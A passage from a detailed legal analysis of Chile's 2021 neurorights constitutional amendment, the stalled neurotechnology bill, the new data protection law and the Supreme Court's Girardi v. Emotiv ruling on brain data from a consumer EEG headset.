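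Senator Francisco Huenchumilla voted in favour but asked the committee to invite professors of constitutional law, because the distinguished lawyer it had heard specialised in litigation. He thought the constitution should deal with the effect of technology on people's rights and leave the use of particular tools to the companion bill. He also reminded his colleagues that the constitution already protected psychic integrity, and that courts in the United States and Colombia adapt old provisions to new times by interpreting them.

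Senator José Miguel Insulza had abstained at first. After hearing Huenchumilla, he said he had the same doubts about how the Senate was working on the text, and changed his vote to yes. The result was 37–0.

### Three amendments

Senators and the government had until 22 January 2021 to propose changes. President Sebastián Piñera's amendment removed the ban and any mention of the mind beyond "psychic integrity". It covered all of science and technology, from gene editing to social media, but only as a principle. It did not specify who had to do what or mention consent. A judge could have cited it when interpreting the right to integrity, but could hardly have decided a case on it alone, because article 19 already protected life and integrity.

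Girardi's amendment was the strictest. It covered reading neural activity as well as altering it, and it bound everyone because it did not specify whose access it limited. It also required both a statute providing for the case and the consent of the person or their representative. Under a literal reading, a hospital could not have recorded a willing patient's EEG until Congress passed a law allowing it, and Congress could not have let courts order a brain scan of an unwilling suspect.

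A court could have applied this version immediately, because the lack of a statute would itself have made a recording unlawful. It would also have put a legal freeze on ordinary medicine and research, unless judges read the text less literally than it was written. Because it centred on the brain, a company that inferred someone's mood from their typing would have escaped the rule on neural activity, though perhaps not the protection of "mental intimacy" that Girardi wanted to add to number 4.

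Coloma's amendment replaced only part of the motion's opening sentence. It tied integrity to protection against medical interventions "whatever their object", and left the ban on using any technological mechanism in place. The resulting text would clearly have bound surgeons and psychiatrists. Whether it bound a company selling headsets as gadgets would have been uncertain, because a judge would have had to choose between a definition about medicine and a ban about technology in general. The emphasis on medicine was also odd, because Yuste had explained to the committee that Chile's Health Code already covered devices that require neurosurgery, and that the sponsors mainly wanted to extend medical rules to new technologies arriving through consumer electronics.

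### The compromise of April 2021

The committee met again on 8 March, 29 March and 12 April. Couve urged the senators to include only what was essential and to leave the structure of article 19 alone, so as not to affect other rights. By the second meeting, his ministry and the senators' advisers had drafted a joint text.

Diego Izquierdo, Couve's chief of staff, explained the parts of the text to the committee. It began with a principle for science and technology, continued with an instruction to the legislature, and ended with special protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. He added that the instruction allowed Congress to leave matters to lower-ranking rules, such as government regulations. The motion had been stricter, allowing only a statute to limit the right.

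Ramos suggested adding the word "mental" beside "physical and psychic". Lorena Donoso, who teaches law and technology at the University of Chile, argued against it. She valued the draft because it was neutral about technology and biology, and so could protect people against unforeseen scientific developments. She warned that if "mental" were added, a court might conclude that the whole clause was about neurorights.

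The committee left the word out but only partly followed her reasoning. The opening principle and the instruction to regulate the use of technology on people are both neutral, but the special protection at the end covers only brain activity. A judge who wanted to read the clause narrowly could still cite that ending, although the title of the published law refers only to scientific and technological development in the service of people.

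Chahuán, Coloma and Girardi approved the compromise 3–0. According to the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, the committee formally accepted all three January amendments "with modifications". But the compromise took its opening almost word for word from the President's amendment and its concern with neural activity and data from Girardi's, and kept nothing recognisable from Coloma's. It also dropped the motion's ban, the references to identity and freedom, and the requirement of consent, a word that does not appear in the clause.

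Under the motion, anyone who used technology to alter a person without consent would have violated the constitution, though Congress could have made exceptions. The compromise instead requires Congress to write the rules, but sets no deadline and states no consequence if it fails to. In the meantime, a claimant can rely on the duty to respect life and integrity, which is close to what article 19 already guaranteed. A court may use the new wording to interpret that older guarantee, but it has to decide for itself what a headset company owes its customers.

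The compromise did improve on the motion in one respect, by expressly covering information derived from brain activity. It therefore applies to stored recordings, which the motion's ban on altering people did not clearly cover. It also contains no right to enhancement. López Silva and Madrid warn that such a right could create an open-ended market in human improvement, perhaps at the state's expense.

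### The last changes of wording

The text that the Senate sent to the Chamber of Deputies on 21 April 2021 used a weak verb, *propender* (to tend or strive towards). The published law is firmer. The Chilean law firm Carey summarised it in English as regulating "the requirements, conditions and restrictions" for the use of technology on people, "especially safeguarding brain activity".

The word "restrictions" makes it explicit that Congress may limit some uses, although "requirements and conditions" probably already allowed that. The change of verb matters more, because Congress could claim to have striven to protect brain activity by passing a statute that achieved very little. A duty to safeguard it gives critics a better argument that such a statute falls short. Neither change brought back the ban, and the duty still falls on Congress. The Chamber approved the reform on 22 September by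 143 votes to none, with one abstention.

### Girardi on social platforms

Girardi spoke about social platforms almost as often as about brain implants. He described the game *Pokémon Go* as a way to get millions of players to photograph private places that companies wanted to map. He said people's consent to an app's terms is false, because the terms are too long to read and anyone who refuses them cannot use the app. He also said that Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data, had tried to programme voters.

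Goic asked early on how anyone would protect neurorights in practice when, she said, platforms already manipulated people's decisions without their being much aware of it. Girardi replied mainly that legislators had missed their chance to regulate platforms before they became an industry, and that he did not want to repeat the mistake with neurotechnology. He called neurotechnology "the last frontier" because a device might one day act on the brain directly, whereas platforms predict and influence behaviour from data. He planned separate rules for platforms, and by April 2021 he reported that about twenty scientists were working with the committee on addiction to drugs and to platforms.

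The senators knew that influence without brain data was the more common problem, but they started with the rarer one. The motion's ban might have covered a platform that disturbed a user's psychic integrity, if a court had read it that way. The adopted clause covers platforms only through its general principle and whatever Congress decides to regulate. This difference also matters for chatbots.

### Broad agreement or too little scrutiny

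The Senate approved the compromise 39–0 on 21 April 2021. Its supporters saw the vote as proof that politicians could agree on something beyond the next election. There are good reasons for this view. The two-thirds rule already prevents a narrow majority from amending this part of the constitution, and the reform won far more votes than the rule required. Girardi thanked President Piñera for his active support while noting their political differences. The text also changed substantially between the two Senate votes, so the senators did not simply approve what Yuste's group had proposed.

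But the committee heard few people with a reason to object. Yuste, whose ideas the motion adopted, repeatedly took part in the discussions as an expert. The attendance lists include no headset company. In December, Quintana had suggested that Google and the Chinese companies Baidu and Tencent might oppose the reform, but none of them appeared before the committee.

Huenchumilla's request had only a modest effect. Eduardo Aldunate, a professor of constitutional law at the Catholic University of Valparaíso, and Amunátegui Perelló, a professor of private law, attended the committee in 2021, but its report records no remarks by either. Another guest was the film director Werner Herzog, who was making a documentary about the legislation.

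Quinteros was the only senator to set out the critics' case in the April debate. He cited a University of Valparaíso document that described the reform as protecting old human rights from new threats, and mentioned the complaint that Chile was failing to defend rights it already had. He then voted in favour because he thought the disagreement showed the need for a legal starting point. His reason does not answer the argument that the reform was redundant, and nobody else in the chamber addressed it.

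Some senators also described an earlier version of the text. Quintana told the Senate that the new right covered privacy, identity, equality in enhancement and control of algorithmic bias. Chahuán went through the five rights promoted by Yuste's group. Girardi said that the Morningside scientists had written the whole amendment, although his own committee's report credits the compromise to the ministry and the senators' advisers. These speeches suggest that some senators were voting for the aims of the original motion and had not looked closely at how the compromise had changed those aims.

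Insulza was more careful. He read the clause aloud and asked whether Chile had the knowledge to turn it into a law that made sense and could keep up with the technology. He also found it strange to amend a constitution that Chile expected to replace within two years. (Voters rejected both proposed replacements, in 2022 and 2023, so the clause is still in force.) In the end he said he would set his doubts aside because the work was necessary.

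The softer wording probably helps explain the unanimous votes. A general principle and an instruction to a future Congress place no immediate burden on any company, hospital or police force. The original ban would have forced the senators to settle what counts as valid consent and when a court may override a refusal, but the compromise moved those disputes to the companion bill. The votes are therefore good evidence that Chile's politicians agreed the law should protect people's minds, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on how it should do so.

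In April 2021, Senator Alejandro Navarro warned his colleagues about relying on later legislation. The Senate had approved his bill to stop employers from using workers' genetic tests against them in December 2014, but it was still in a committee of the Chamber of Deputies.

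## Turning the clause into working rules: the stalled bill

The neurotechnology bill, Boletín 13.828-19, would put the clause into practice, but it has met the kind of delay Navarro warned about. The bill would settle what the clause leaves open: what counts as consent, which devices companies may sell, what they may do with recordings, who inspects the companies and what penalties they face. The same five senators filed it together with the constitutional reform, and in late 2026 it is still not law.

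The Senate unanimously approved the bill in principle in December 2020, according to El Austral de Valdivia's *Neuroderechos, la ley que puede poner a chile en la vanguardia mundial* (2021). The Future Challenges committee then rewrote it over twelve sessions between April and December 2021. Marzuca Abumohor's *Neuroderecho* (2023), a law thesis at the University of Chile, reproduces the version that the Senate passed and describes the debate behind it. The thesis supervisor, Lorena Donoso, was one of the lawyers who advised the committee.

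### Which devices and data the bill covers

The 2020 bill defined neurotechnologies as non-drug devices, methods or instruments with a "direct or indirect" connection to the nervous system. This could arguably include a screen, which connects indirectly through the eyes. The Senate's version covers devices or instruments that connect to the central nervous system to read, record or modify brain activity and the information from it. That clearly includes headsets and implants, but probably wouldn't include a social media app or a chatbot.

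The committee also removed several terms. It dropped "neurorights" because no later article used the word, and "brain-computer interface" because the main definition already covered it. Donoso, Yuste and a health ministry adviser argued against a category of "high-risk" neurotechnologies, since nobody could reliably sort devices by risk in advance.

The Senate's version defines neural data as information obtained from the activity of a person's neurons that contains "a representation of brain activity". A raw EEG recording fits that definition, but an attention score that software calculates from it may not, because a company could argue that the score represents the wearer's state of mind rather than brain activity. The constitutional clause is broader and covers information that comes from brain activity, so the bill could protect less than the constitution requires.

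### A medical model for consumer products

The bill extends medical rules to consumer devices, as its sponsors had planned. Alba Alvarado (2022), in *Neuroderechos*, calls this approach the "medical model". Article 1 of the Senate's version therefore fills any gaps in the bill with two health laws, Law 20.120 on research and Law 20.584 on patients' rights.

Amunátegui Perelló told the committee that the greatest threats would come from commerce, and a colleague from the Catholic University of Maule feared that the reference to Law 20.120 would make the bill look like a research law. Yuste and Girardi shared the worry but favored medical concepts, because companies would then have to meet medical standards. Donoso suggested using consumer law for games and gadgets, but others answered that it would not cover cognitive enhancement.

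The medical model protects buyers better than an app's terms of service do. But a clinic has staff who can explain risks and answer questions, while a company selling meditation headbands online usually does not. Alba Alvarado, who is otherwise sympathetic to the project, doubts that medical protocols will suit leisure products and thinks these will need their own rules.

### Consent

Under article 4, people are free to use any permitted neurotechnology on themselves. Using it on another person requires that person's free, prior and informed consent, given expressly and in writing, and the person can withdraw it. If someone cannot consent, whoever legally decides for them may consent on their behalf. Medical uses follow the consent rules of Law 20.584, and research follows those of Law 20.120.

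It is unclear how this applies to a headset that customers put on themselves. The customer is freely using a permitted device, so the company might argue that it is not "intervening" in anyone and needs no written consent for the device itself. The company would still need consent to use the recordings under the article on data.

Pedro Maldonado, a neuroscientist at the University of Chile, warned the committee that scientists cannot list every risk of acting on the nervous system because they do not always know them all. Article 5 now requires consent forms to describe possible effects according to the available evidence. Article 6 adds that the installation and operation of a device must be essentially reversible, except for therapeutic uses.

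### Neural data as organs, then as sensitive data

La Tercera's *Neurodatos* reported that in December 2020 the committee approved a version that gave neural data the same legal status as organs, so that nobody could traffic in them. Yuste's group had proposed the same idea in 2017. The idea is attractive because it does not depend on consent. A company could not buy someone's recordings even if the person clicked "I agree".

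The comparison with organs has limits. A company can copy a recording any number of times, whereas a kidney can go to only one recipient. A rule written for transplants also offers little guidance on ordinary operations such as storing a recording, sharing it with a researcher or correcting an error in it.

The Senate's version drops the organ model. Article 11 makes neural data confidential as a general rule and allows others to collect, store, process or transfer them only for legitimate purposes that the person knows about and has agreed to. It treats them as sensitive data under the 1999 data protection law (Law 19.628) or any law that replaces it. Companies could therefore trade in recordings with the user's agreement, which brings back Girardi's concern that nobody reads apps' terms.

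The committee also argued about recordings without names. The science minister wanted the bill to use the term "personal neural data", and Amunátegui Perelló and the bioethics lawyer Paulina Ramos saw no reason to regulate anonymous statistics. Girardi thought even anonymous data could be used to do harm. The final definition omits the word "personal", which favours Girardi's view. If a headset company keeps a copy without the user's name for research, as in the earlier example, the user could argue that article 11 forbids this without consent, even if the copy no longer identifies anyone.

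Another proposal would have let prosecutors extract a suspect's neural data by force, with a judge's permission, if they had well-founded suspicions and no other evidence was available. The Senate's version neither grants this power nor expressly bans forced extraction. It therefore leaves judges to decide whether mental privacy is absolute, a question Wajnerman had put to the committee.

### Authorisation and supervision

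Article 7 would require the Public Health Institute, the agency that controls medicines and medical devices, to register every neurotechnology before anyone uses it on people. This would fill a gap. In 2024 the institute concluded that Emotiv's headset was not a medical device and was therefore outside its ordinary powers. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* concludes that Chile has no clear regulator to check non-medical products, or the scores and profiles their software generates, before harm occurs. Registration would give the institute authority over the headset, but not necessarily over everything the software infers.

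Under article 8, the health authority may restrict or ban uses that impair fundamental rights. The examples include uses that:

- influence a person's conduct without prior consent;
- exploit the vulnerabilities of specific groups;
- extract data without authorisation or consent;
- harm neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to change with experience, especially in children and adolescents.

The first two examples describe manipulation, and officials could act on them without waiting for a victim to sue. But they apply only to neurotechnology as the bill defines it. Chile's separate AI bill would have to deal with someone who used a persuasive app to exploit the same weakness.

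The committee had trouble finding a supervisor. It considered three ministries, a new body and the National Bioethics Commission, which Law 20.120 had created in 2006 and which still had no members in 2021. Marzuca Abumohor records agreement on a National Neuroscience Council with powers to prohibit and sanction, but the Senate's version doesn't include one. Instead, the health authorities would supervise, under detailed regulations that the health and science ministries would have six months to write. The bill sets no fine of its own for selling an unregistered headset or misusing a recording.

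### Compensation and prison

Article 9 makes producers, suppliers and anyone who administers neurotechnology to a consumer strictly liable for the damage it causes, so an injured person does not have to prove negligence. The liability is joint, so the person can claim the whole amount from any of them, and whoever pays can recover a share from the others. Defendants escape liability in four cases: the victim caused or contributed to the damage, someone used the device for an unauthorised purpose, the person administering it acted maliciously and was solely to blame, or someone else's crime caused the harm.

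The science ministry's chief lawyer objected that strict liability would raise prices and limit access. Amunátegui Perelló replied that the aviation industry had developed under the same rule by taking out insurance. Strict liability suits neurotechnology in one respect, because a customer could rarely show what went wrong inside a proprietary device. The customer would still have to prove that the device caused the harm, which is difficult when the harm is a change in mood or personality.

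Article 10 makes it a crime to alter another person's will by secretly using neurotechnology, with a prison term of 541 days to three years, or up to five years if the act affects several people. The wording also covers applications that are hidden or "not intended for legitimate advertising". The drafters did not define legitimate advertising, so a court would have to decide how to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

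The senators had a similar problem with elections. One proposal would have punished anyone who used neurotechnology to change a person's vote without their knowledge. An adviser to Coloma pointed out that a prosecutor would have to prove how the person had originally meant to vote, despite the secret ballot. Donoso suggested punishing the attempt to influence the vote instead. The Senate kept only a separate offence of using neurotechnology to prevent someone from voting freely. A prosecutor could perhaps still use article 10 against vote manipulation, but would face the same problem of proof.

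### The clinical and research objections

Doctors and researchers objected mainly to the consent rules and the breadth of the definition. According to Belisario and colleagues, Ruiz and colleagues argued in 2021 that the bill would bar brain-computer interfaces for patients who cannot consent. Some paralysed patients cannot communicate without such an interface, so they may be unable to consent to one until they have it. A ban would leave them isolated and dependent, and deprive their families and carers of contact with them.

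Belisario and colleagues fear for other treatments too. Electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient, and deep brain stimulation are sometimes the only options left in severe psychiatric or neurological illness. Both modify brain activity and so count as neurotechnology. The monitoring that anaesthetists and neurosurgeons rely on may also count, as may spinal stimulation for chronic pain. After a stroke or a serious accident, there may be no time to get anyone's consent.

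A broad definition does not by itself prohibit a treatment. Many patients who receive deep brain stimulation can consent to it, and doctors already ask them to. The objection is strongest for people who cannot consent, and in their case it depends on whether the law lets someone else decide for them and makes an exception for emergencies.

Critics cite Law 20.584 of 2012 as a warning. Its article 28 barred anyone with a mental or intellectual disability who could not express their wishes from scientific research. *Chilean neurorights legislation and its relevance for mental health* (Cornejo-Plaza, 2023) explains that this ruled out all biomedical research on people in a vegetative state or with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Congress meant the article to protect vulnerable patients, but it also prevented studies that might have helped them.

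Congress replaced article 28 in 2021, through Law 21.331 on mental health care. Cornejo-Plaza writes that research on people without the capacity to consent is still not allowed, but the new article she quotes does allow it under strict conditions:

- The condition that prevents consent must be a necessary characteristic of the group under study.
- Researchers may not enrol someone whose condition is treatable and who could regain the capacity to consent.
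- The study must offer a potential direct benefit and carry minimal risk.
- An independent ethics committee and the regional health authority must approve it.

People with neurodegenerative or psychiatric diseases may also consent in advance. The minimal-risk requirement would probably still exclude most brain implant trials, because they involve surgery.

The precedent shows that a badly drafted protective rule can do harm for nine years before Congress repairs it, but not that the neurotechnology bill repeats the mistake. Cornejo-Plaza, who took part in the Senate discussions and says she was invited as a dissenter, argues that health legislation would still govern biomedical research and that the new rules mainly address commercial uses. Her defence fits the Senate's version better than the 2020 bill, whose article 3 on consent drew the clinical criticism.

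The table sets the main objections against the version that the Senate passed.

| Objection | What the Senate's version provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who cannot consent lose access to brain-computer interfaces | A legal representative may consent for them | Largely met |
| Consent rules block emergency care | Medical uses follow Law 20.584, which allows some urgent treatment without consent | Met, if courts apply its exceptions |
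| Deep brain stimulation and electroconvulsive therapy become unlawful | Both remain available with consent but need registration; therapy is exempt from the rule on reversibility | Mostly met |
| Spinal stimulation falls under the bill | It does so only if it counts as modifying brain activity | Unclear |
| Doctors cannot list unknown risks | Consent forms describe effects according to available evidence | Met |
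| Research on people who cannot consent remains restricted | Research consent follows Law 20.120; the limits of the new article 28 remain | Not met |

Belisario and colleagues still describe the pending bill as a ban on neurotechnology for patients who cannot consent, but they overlook the part of article 4 that lets others decide for those patients.

The amendments may also have created a new problem for clinicians. Article 10 punishes anyone whose use of neurotechnology causes death or serious injury with three to ten years in prison. It adds a condition about foreseeable violent behaviour by the person the device was used on, but the wording is so unclear that the condition may not apply when the patient is the one harmed. Read literally, the article could apply to a surgeon whose patient dies during an implant operation. A court would probably look for fault before convicting, but Congress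 could remove the doubt by requiring recklessness or intent.

### Where the bill stands

The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies and stalled there. When Alba Alvarado checked its record in November 2022, it had not moved since 1 March. Later that month, Girardi left the Senate and President Piñera left office, so the bill lost its chief sponsor and a government that had helped to draft it. This may explain part of the delay, though deputies also had reasons to wait, given the clinical objections and the unfinished work on data protection.

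In an article accepted in July 2025, Belisario and colleagues thought the bill was unlikely to be revived, noting that the President had not renewed its urgency, a designation that gives Congress a deadline for dealing with it. The Chamber's science committee took the bill up again in April 2026. According to Stanford Law School, the committee heard presentations in the week of 6 April and scheduled a session for the following week to hear experts, including Yuste.

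The bill is therefore active again, but these hearings are its latest known step and it remains far from adoption. The Chamber would have to approve it, and any changes would go back to the Senate. Deputies have good reason to make changes, because the text dates from 2021 and Chile has since passed a new data protection law.

The failed attempts to replace the constitution did not settle the matter either, although Cornejo-Plaza had expected the second one, in 2023, to reopen the discussion of neurorights.

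### The new data protection law

Law 21.719, which Congress passed in 2024, may bring headset companies under supervision before the neurotechnology bill does. It updates the 1999 law and creates a Personal Data Protection Agency that can investigate and fine companies. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, roughly 1.5 million US dollars, and large companies that reoffend can face higher fines.

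The law includes health data, biometric data and a person's "human biological profile" among sensitive data, but it does not name neural data. A clinical EEG would normally count as health data. A recording from a gaming headset might fall under one of these headings, but a company could dispute that. The neurotechnology bill would end the dispute by adding neural data to the list, and Congress could pass that provision alone, without resolving the arguments about registration or criminal law.

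The new law would help with the unnamed research copy in the earlier example, because the agency could inspect the company on its own initiative. It also covers sleep trackers and typing apps, which addresses part of Susser and Cabrera's complaint about rules limited to brain data. But because the law deals with information about identifiable people, it does not require anyone to test a brain stimulator before selling it, and it offers little to a person whose mood a device has altered without storing any data.

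Its supervision has not begun either. The law was due to apply from 1 December 2026, and the agency should have been operating by 1 June. In August, *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026) reported that the agency did not yet exist and that associations of large companies wanted a delay, arguing that its absence left them without legal certainty. The government then proposed a postponement. *Protección de datos personales* (Senado de Chile, 2026) explains that the proposal would leave the duties in the law unchanged and enlarge the agency's governing council from three members to five.

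In November Congress approved a delay of the data protection law until 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) adds that the measure provides for appointing the council early, so that the agency can publish its criteria before the law applies. The El Mostrador column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argues that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if the government uses them to appoint the council, set up the agency and issue guidance on time. Until the law takes effect, a Chilean who wants a headset company to delete brain recordings has to rely on the 1999 law and on the courts, as Girardi did.

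## Enforcing the clause in court: Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi v. Emotiv (case number 105065-2023) is the first case in which Chile's Supreme Court invoked the clause on brain activity. On 9 August 2023 the court ruled for Guido Girardi, who had helped write the clause, against Emotiv, the San Francisco company that had sold him a headset. His supporters call the ruling the world's first neurorights judgment. Several Chilean lawyers think the case was an ordinary dispute about personal data and that the court decided it under the wrong law.

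### The purchase and the claim

Emotiv's Insight is a wireless headband with five electrodes that sends EEG recordings to the user's computer. Girardi ordered one from the company's website on 28 February 2022, in his last weeks as a senator, and opened an account in April, after leaving office. Natalia Monti, the legal director of the Kamanau Foundation, gives these dates in *En defensa de los neuroderechos*, an essay collection edited by Sánchez, Colombara and Monti (2024). The foundation sponsored the lawsuit, and its president, Ciro Colombara, is the lawyer who had assured senators that the original motion covered mental privacy.

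Girardi used the free licence and accepted Emotiv's terms twice, once when he created his account and again when he linked the headset to it. According to Monti, the company then told him that his recordings would stay in its cloud and that he could not export them until he bought the paid "PRO" licence. He decided not to buy it but still recorded his brain activity.

His lawyers filed a *recurso de protección* with the Santiago court of appeals that same month. They relied on four guarantees in article 19 of the constitution: physical and psychic integrity (number 1, including the new clause), private life and personal data (number 4), freedom of conscience (number 6) and property (number 24). They also argued that Emotiv had breached Law 19.628, the 1999 data protection law, by failing to take due care of the data and by keeping users' brain data for "scientific and historical" research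 even after the users closed their accounts.

In his claim, Girardi listed the risks that someone might identify him from his recordings, hack them, sell them, use them to monitor him or reuse them for purposes he had not agreed to. He did not allege that any of this had happened.

Emotiv had no office in Chile, but Girardi's lawyers argued that this could not deprive a person in Chile of constitutional protection. The company received notice of the claim by email and answered in November 2022. The case showed that the *recurso de protección* can reach a foreign company that sells to Chileans online.

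### Emotiv's defence

According to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023), Emotiv accused Girardi of using the action as an instrument for other ends and denied having done anything illegal or arbitrary. Its main arguments were:

- **The product.** The Insight is a non-invasive device for self-tracking and field research, and Emotiv does not sell it as a medical device.
- **Consent.** Girardi expressly agreed to the processing of his personal and brain data.
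- **Harm.** The risks he listed are hypothetical, and every online service that handles personal data runs them.
- **Deletion.** Users can withdraw their consent at any time. Girardi never asked to do so, and did not answer the emails that Emotiv sent him about it.
- **Research data.** Emotiv anonymises and encrypts the data it keeps for research and stores them apart from users' personal data. They are therefore "statistical data", which Law 19.628 does not cover.

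Some accounts of the case omit or contradict the argument about deletion. Amunátegui Perelló, in the collection edited by Sánchez and colleagues, writes that Emotiv reportedly refused to erase the recordings when Girardi tried to close his account. No such request appears in the judgment, where Girardi objects to the company's policy of keeping research data from closed accounts. The disagreement was therefore over what Emotiv could keep without asking again.

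The defence was inconsistent on that point. Emotiv said it pseudonymised users' data, which means replacing the name with a code and storing the key separately. It also said the research data were fully anonymous, which means nobody can trace them to a person. Data protection law covers pseudonymised data but not anonymous data. For Sánchez and colleagues, Juan Córdoba-Marentes of the Universidad de La Sabana in Colombia compared the privacy policies in the case file. He found that Emotiv gives each account an identification number and attaches the same number to that account's EEG recordings. Anyone with access to the account can restore the link, so he concludes that the recordings are pseudonymised and remain personal data.

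He also found that Emotiv had changed its position during the lawsuit. Its August 2020 policy listed EEG data as personal information, which the company could share for research or sell. In a new policy in June 2022, it stated without explanation that the same data were not personal information. The new policy made it easier to withdraw consent, but the terms of service still gave Emotiv a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use the recordings. The change suggests that an ordinary customer would have struggled to work out what they had agreed to, though its timing does not prove that the lawsuit prompted it.

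### The appeals court rejects the claim and orders deletion

The Santiago court of appeals ruled against Girardi on 24 May 2023. *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”* (Pino Pino, 2025) gives the fullest account of its reasoning. The judges treated the dispute as one between a buyer and a seller. Girardi had consented at every stage, and contracts are binding under Chile's Civil Code. A *recurso de protección* also requires a current and concrete threat to a particular person, but the judges found only risks described in the abstract.

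The judges held that Chile's data protection law, Law 19.628, covers private companies and extends to cyberspace, and that Emotiv had complied with it. They rejected the claim but still ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data within 15 days, because the company had said it was willing to.

Girardi already had a deletion order when he appealed. He did not yet have a finding that Emotiv had violated his rights, or an order that would affect the company's other customers.

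### The Supreme Court's reversal

Five judges of the Supreme Court's Third Chamber heard the appeal, and Ángela Vivanco wrote the judgment. It replaces almost all of the lower court's reasoning.

The Supreme Court of Chile began with the new clause, which it called "a direct mandate of protection". It then cited the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights and two UNESCO declarations, on science and on bioethics, as evidence that science must respect human rights.

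The court then considered consent under Article 11 of Law 20.120, the 2006 law on biomedical research, which requires prior, express, free and informed consent for all scientific research on a human being. Emotiv had argued that it could freely use anonymised recordings as statistics. The judges replied that this overlooked whether users had agreed to research in the first place. They held that customers who accept a device's terms have not tacitly agreed to take part in a study, and that the company needs specific consent that states the purpose of the research.

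The judges then considered the sale of the headset. They reasoned that brain activity used to be entirely private and that only medical staff dealt with it, so "the relevant authority" must examine such devices before companies may sell them in Chile. They found that Emotiv had violated numbers 1 and 4 of article 19 by selling the Insight without all the relevant authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. They also noted that the device lacked a customs destination certificate.

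The table compares what Girardi asked for with what he got.

| Girardi's request | Court of appeals, May 2023 | Supreme Court, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotiv changes its privacy policy for users in Chile | Refused | Not ordered; the agencies must see that data handling follows the law |
| Emotiv stops selling the Insight in Chile until it does | Refused | Not ordered; the Public Health Institute and customs must review the device |
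| Emotiv deletes his brain data | Ordered within 15 days | Ordered "without further formality", for everything stored from his use of the device |

The court did not suspend sales, although the Brazilian law professor Ana Maria D'Ávila Lopes writes in the Kamanau collection that it did. The court also did not discuss the claims based on property and freedom of conscience. Omitting freedom of conscience is a loss for anyone interested in cognitive autonomy, because it is the closest of the four guarantees to control over one's own thinking.

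Summaries also differ on what violated Girardi's rights. Stanford Law School, following the Chilean judiciary's press summary, reports that both selling the device and storing his brain data did. According to the judgment itself, the violation was selling the headset without authorisation and evaluation, and SCJN (2025), a summary on the website of Mexico's Supreme Court, describes it the same way. That finding depends on whether the law required any authorisations, and it doesn't provide the guidance that a finding against storage would have given every company that holds brain recordings.

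### How much work the new clause did

The clause instructs Congress, so calling it a "direct" mandate suggests that it also binds companies and courts before Congress passes the implementing statute. That would be an important step, but the Supreme Court of Chile did not explain how the wording supports it, or who owes what to whom under the mandate.

The court's use of the clause's history does not help much either. The judges quoted a passage from the preamble to the senators' 2020 motion. The passage deals with computing, privacy and gene editing and does not mention the brain, and the Senate had since replaced the text that the preamble introduced.

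Pablo Contreras, a law professor at the Universidad Central de Chile, concludes in the Kamanau collection that the clause did not decide the case. He reads it as giving claimants no enforceable right. Pino Pino agrees that the court mentioned the clause but did not use it, since the judges never said what it means or assessed whether Emotiv's conduct complied with it.

If the same lawsuit had been brought before the amendment, the deletion order would have survived, because the appeals court ordered deletion without relying on the clause. The rule on research consent and the guarantees of psychic integrity and private life are also older than the clause. Only the demand for an official review before sale lacks an obvious older source, since the health authorities had told the appeals court that the law required no authorisation to sell the headset. The clause's duty to give brain activity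 special protection could have supported that demand, but the judges based it on the novelty of the technology and the State's general duty to anticipate its effects.

The clause may still have influenced how seriously the court took the case. Pino Pino thinks the claim failed the usual procedural tests and suggests that the constitutional reform may explain why the court went ahead anyway. If so, the clause worked as a signal, roughly as its more cautious defenders had hoped.

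Others give the judgment more credit. Rodriguez Astudillo (2024), in *Tratamiento de los Neurodatos en Chile*, welcomes it because it gives courts a standard for protecting brain data until there is a statute. He thinks the court implied that the Insight is a medical device, but the court did not hold that. Amunátegui Perelló calls the judgment well reasoned and precise, and expects it to become the basis for a right to mental privacy. The ruling on research consent supports his view most strongly, because it is clear enough for another court to apply. But it would apply equally to heart-rate recordings or typing data, so it has little to do with the brain in particular.

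### Research law in place of data law

Critics object most strongly to the court's use of Law 20.120. Article 11 of that law concerns scientific research "on a human being", and Contreras points out that the court never explained why analysing stored, anonymised recordings fits that description. He argues that the court should have based the deletion order on the constitutional right to the protection of personal data, which it neither invoked nor analysed.

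Bravo (2024), a law professor at Esade in Barcelona, makes a broader complaint. He compares the Insight to a smartwatch that records its owner's pulse, and says the court turned a personal gadget into an instrument of biomedical research without considering the consequences. A *recurso de protección* is an emergency remedy for one person, and he thinks judges should not use it to change the rules under which a whole product is sold.

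However, Emotiv's own statements gave the research argument a basis. The company told the court that it kept data for scientific research, and EMOTIV's *Regulatory Compliance* page lists "research applications and personal use" as the purposes of its products. It is reasonable to require research consent when a company does research with its customers' recordings, but much less reasonable to treat everyone who puts on the headset to meditate as a research subject. The judgment does not distinguish between the two situations.

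Article 11 also has formal requirements that suit a hospital better than an app. The participant, the research director and the head of the institution must all sign a consent document, and the researchers must ask for consent again whenever the terms change significantly. The court quoted these requirements but did not say whether Emotiv had to meet them for each Chilean customer.

Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino argue in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* that the judges could also have used the data protection law, Law 19.628, by treating brain recordings as sensitive data even though the law does not name them. European lawyers treated genetic data this way before legislation mentioned them. Emotiv would then have needed suitable safeguards and consent for identified purposes. The authors doubt that it met these conditions, because it gave only generic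 information about future uses and did not explain how its "anonymisation" would stop anyone from re-identifying users.

This route would have forced the court to decide whether the recordings were anonymous, and the answer would have mattered to every company with a similar database. Instead, the judges accepted Emotiv's description of the data as anonymised and held that the company needed consent anyway. Their approach helps users in one way, by protecting the unnamed research copy, where data protection law is weakest.

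The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything stored from Girardi's use of the headset. But the company could find and delete his recordings in the research copy only if they were not truly anonymous, in which case Law 19.628 applied all along.

Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues favour neurorights because they think data protection law deals with separate pieces of data and neglects the information that software builds from them. The judgment does not fill this gap. According to Stanford Law School, the Insight also produces performance metrics, detects facial expressions and responds to "mental commands". The deletion order is wide enough to include any scores stored from Girardi's sessions, but the court set no general rule for such scores.

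### The agencies report back

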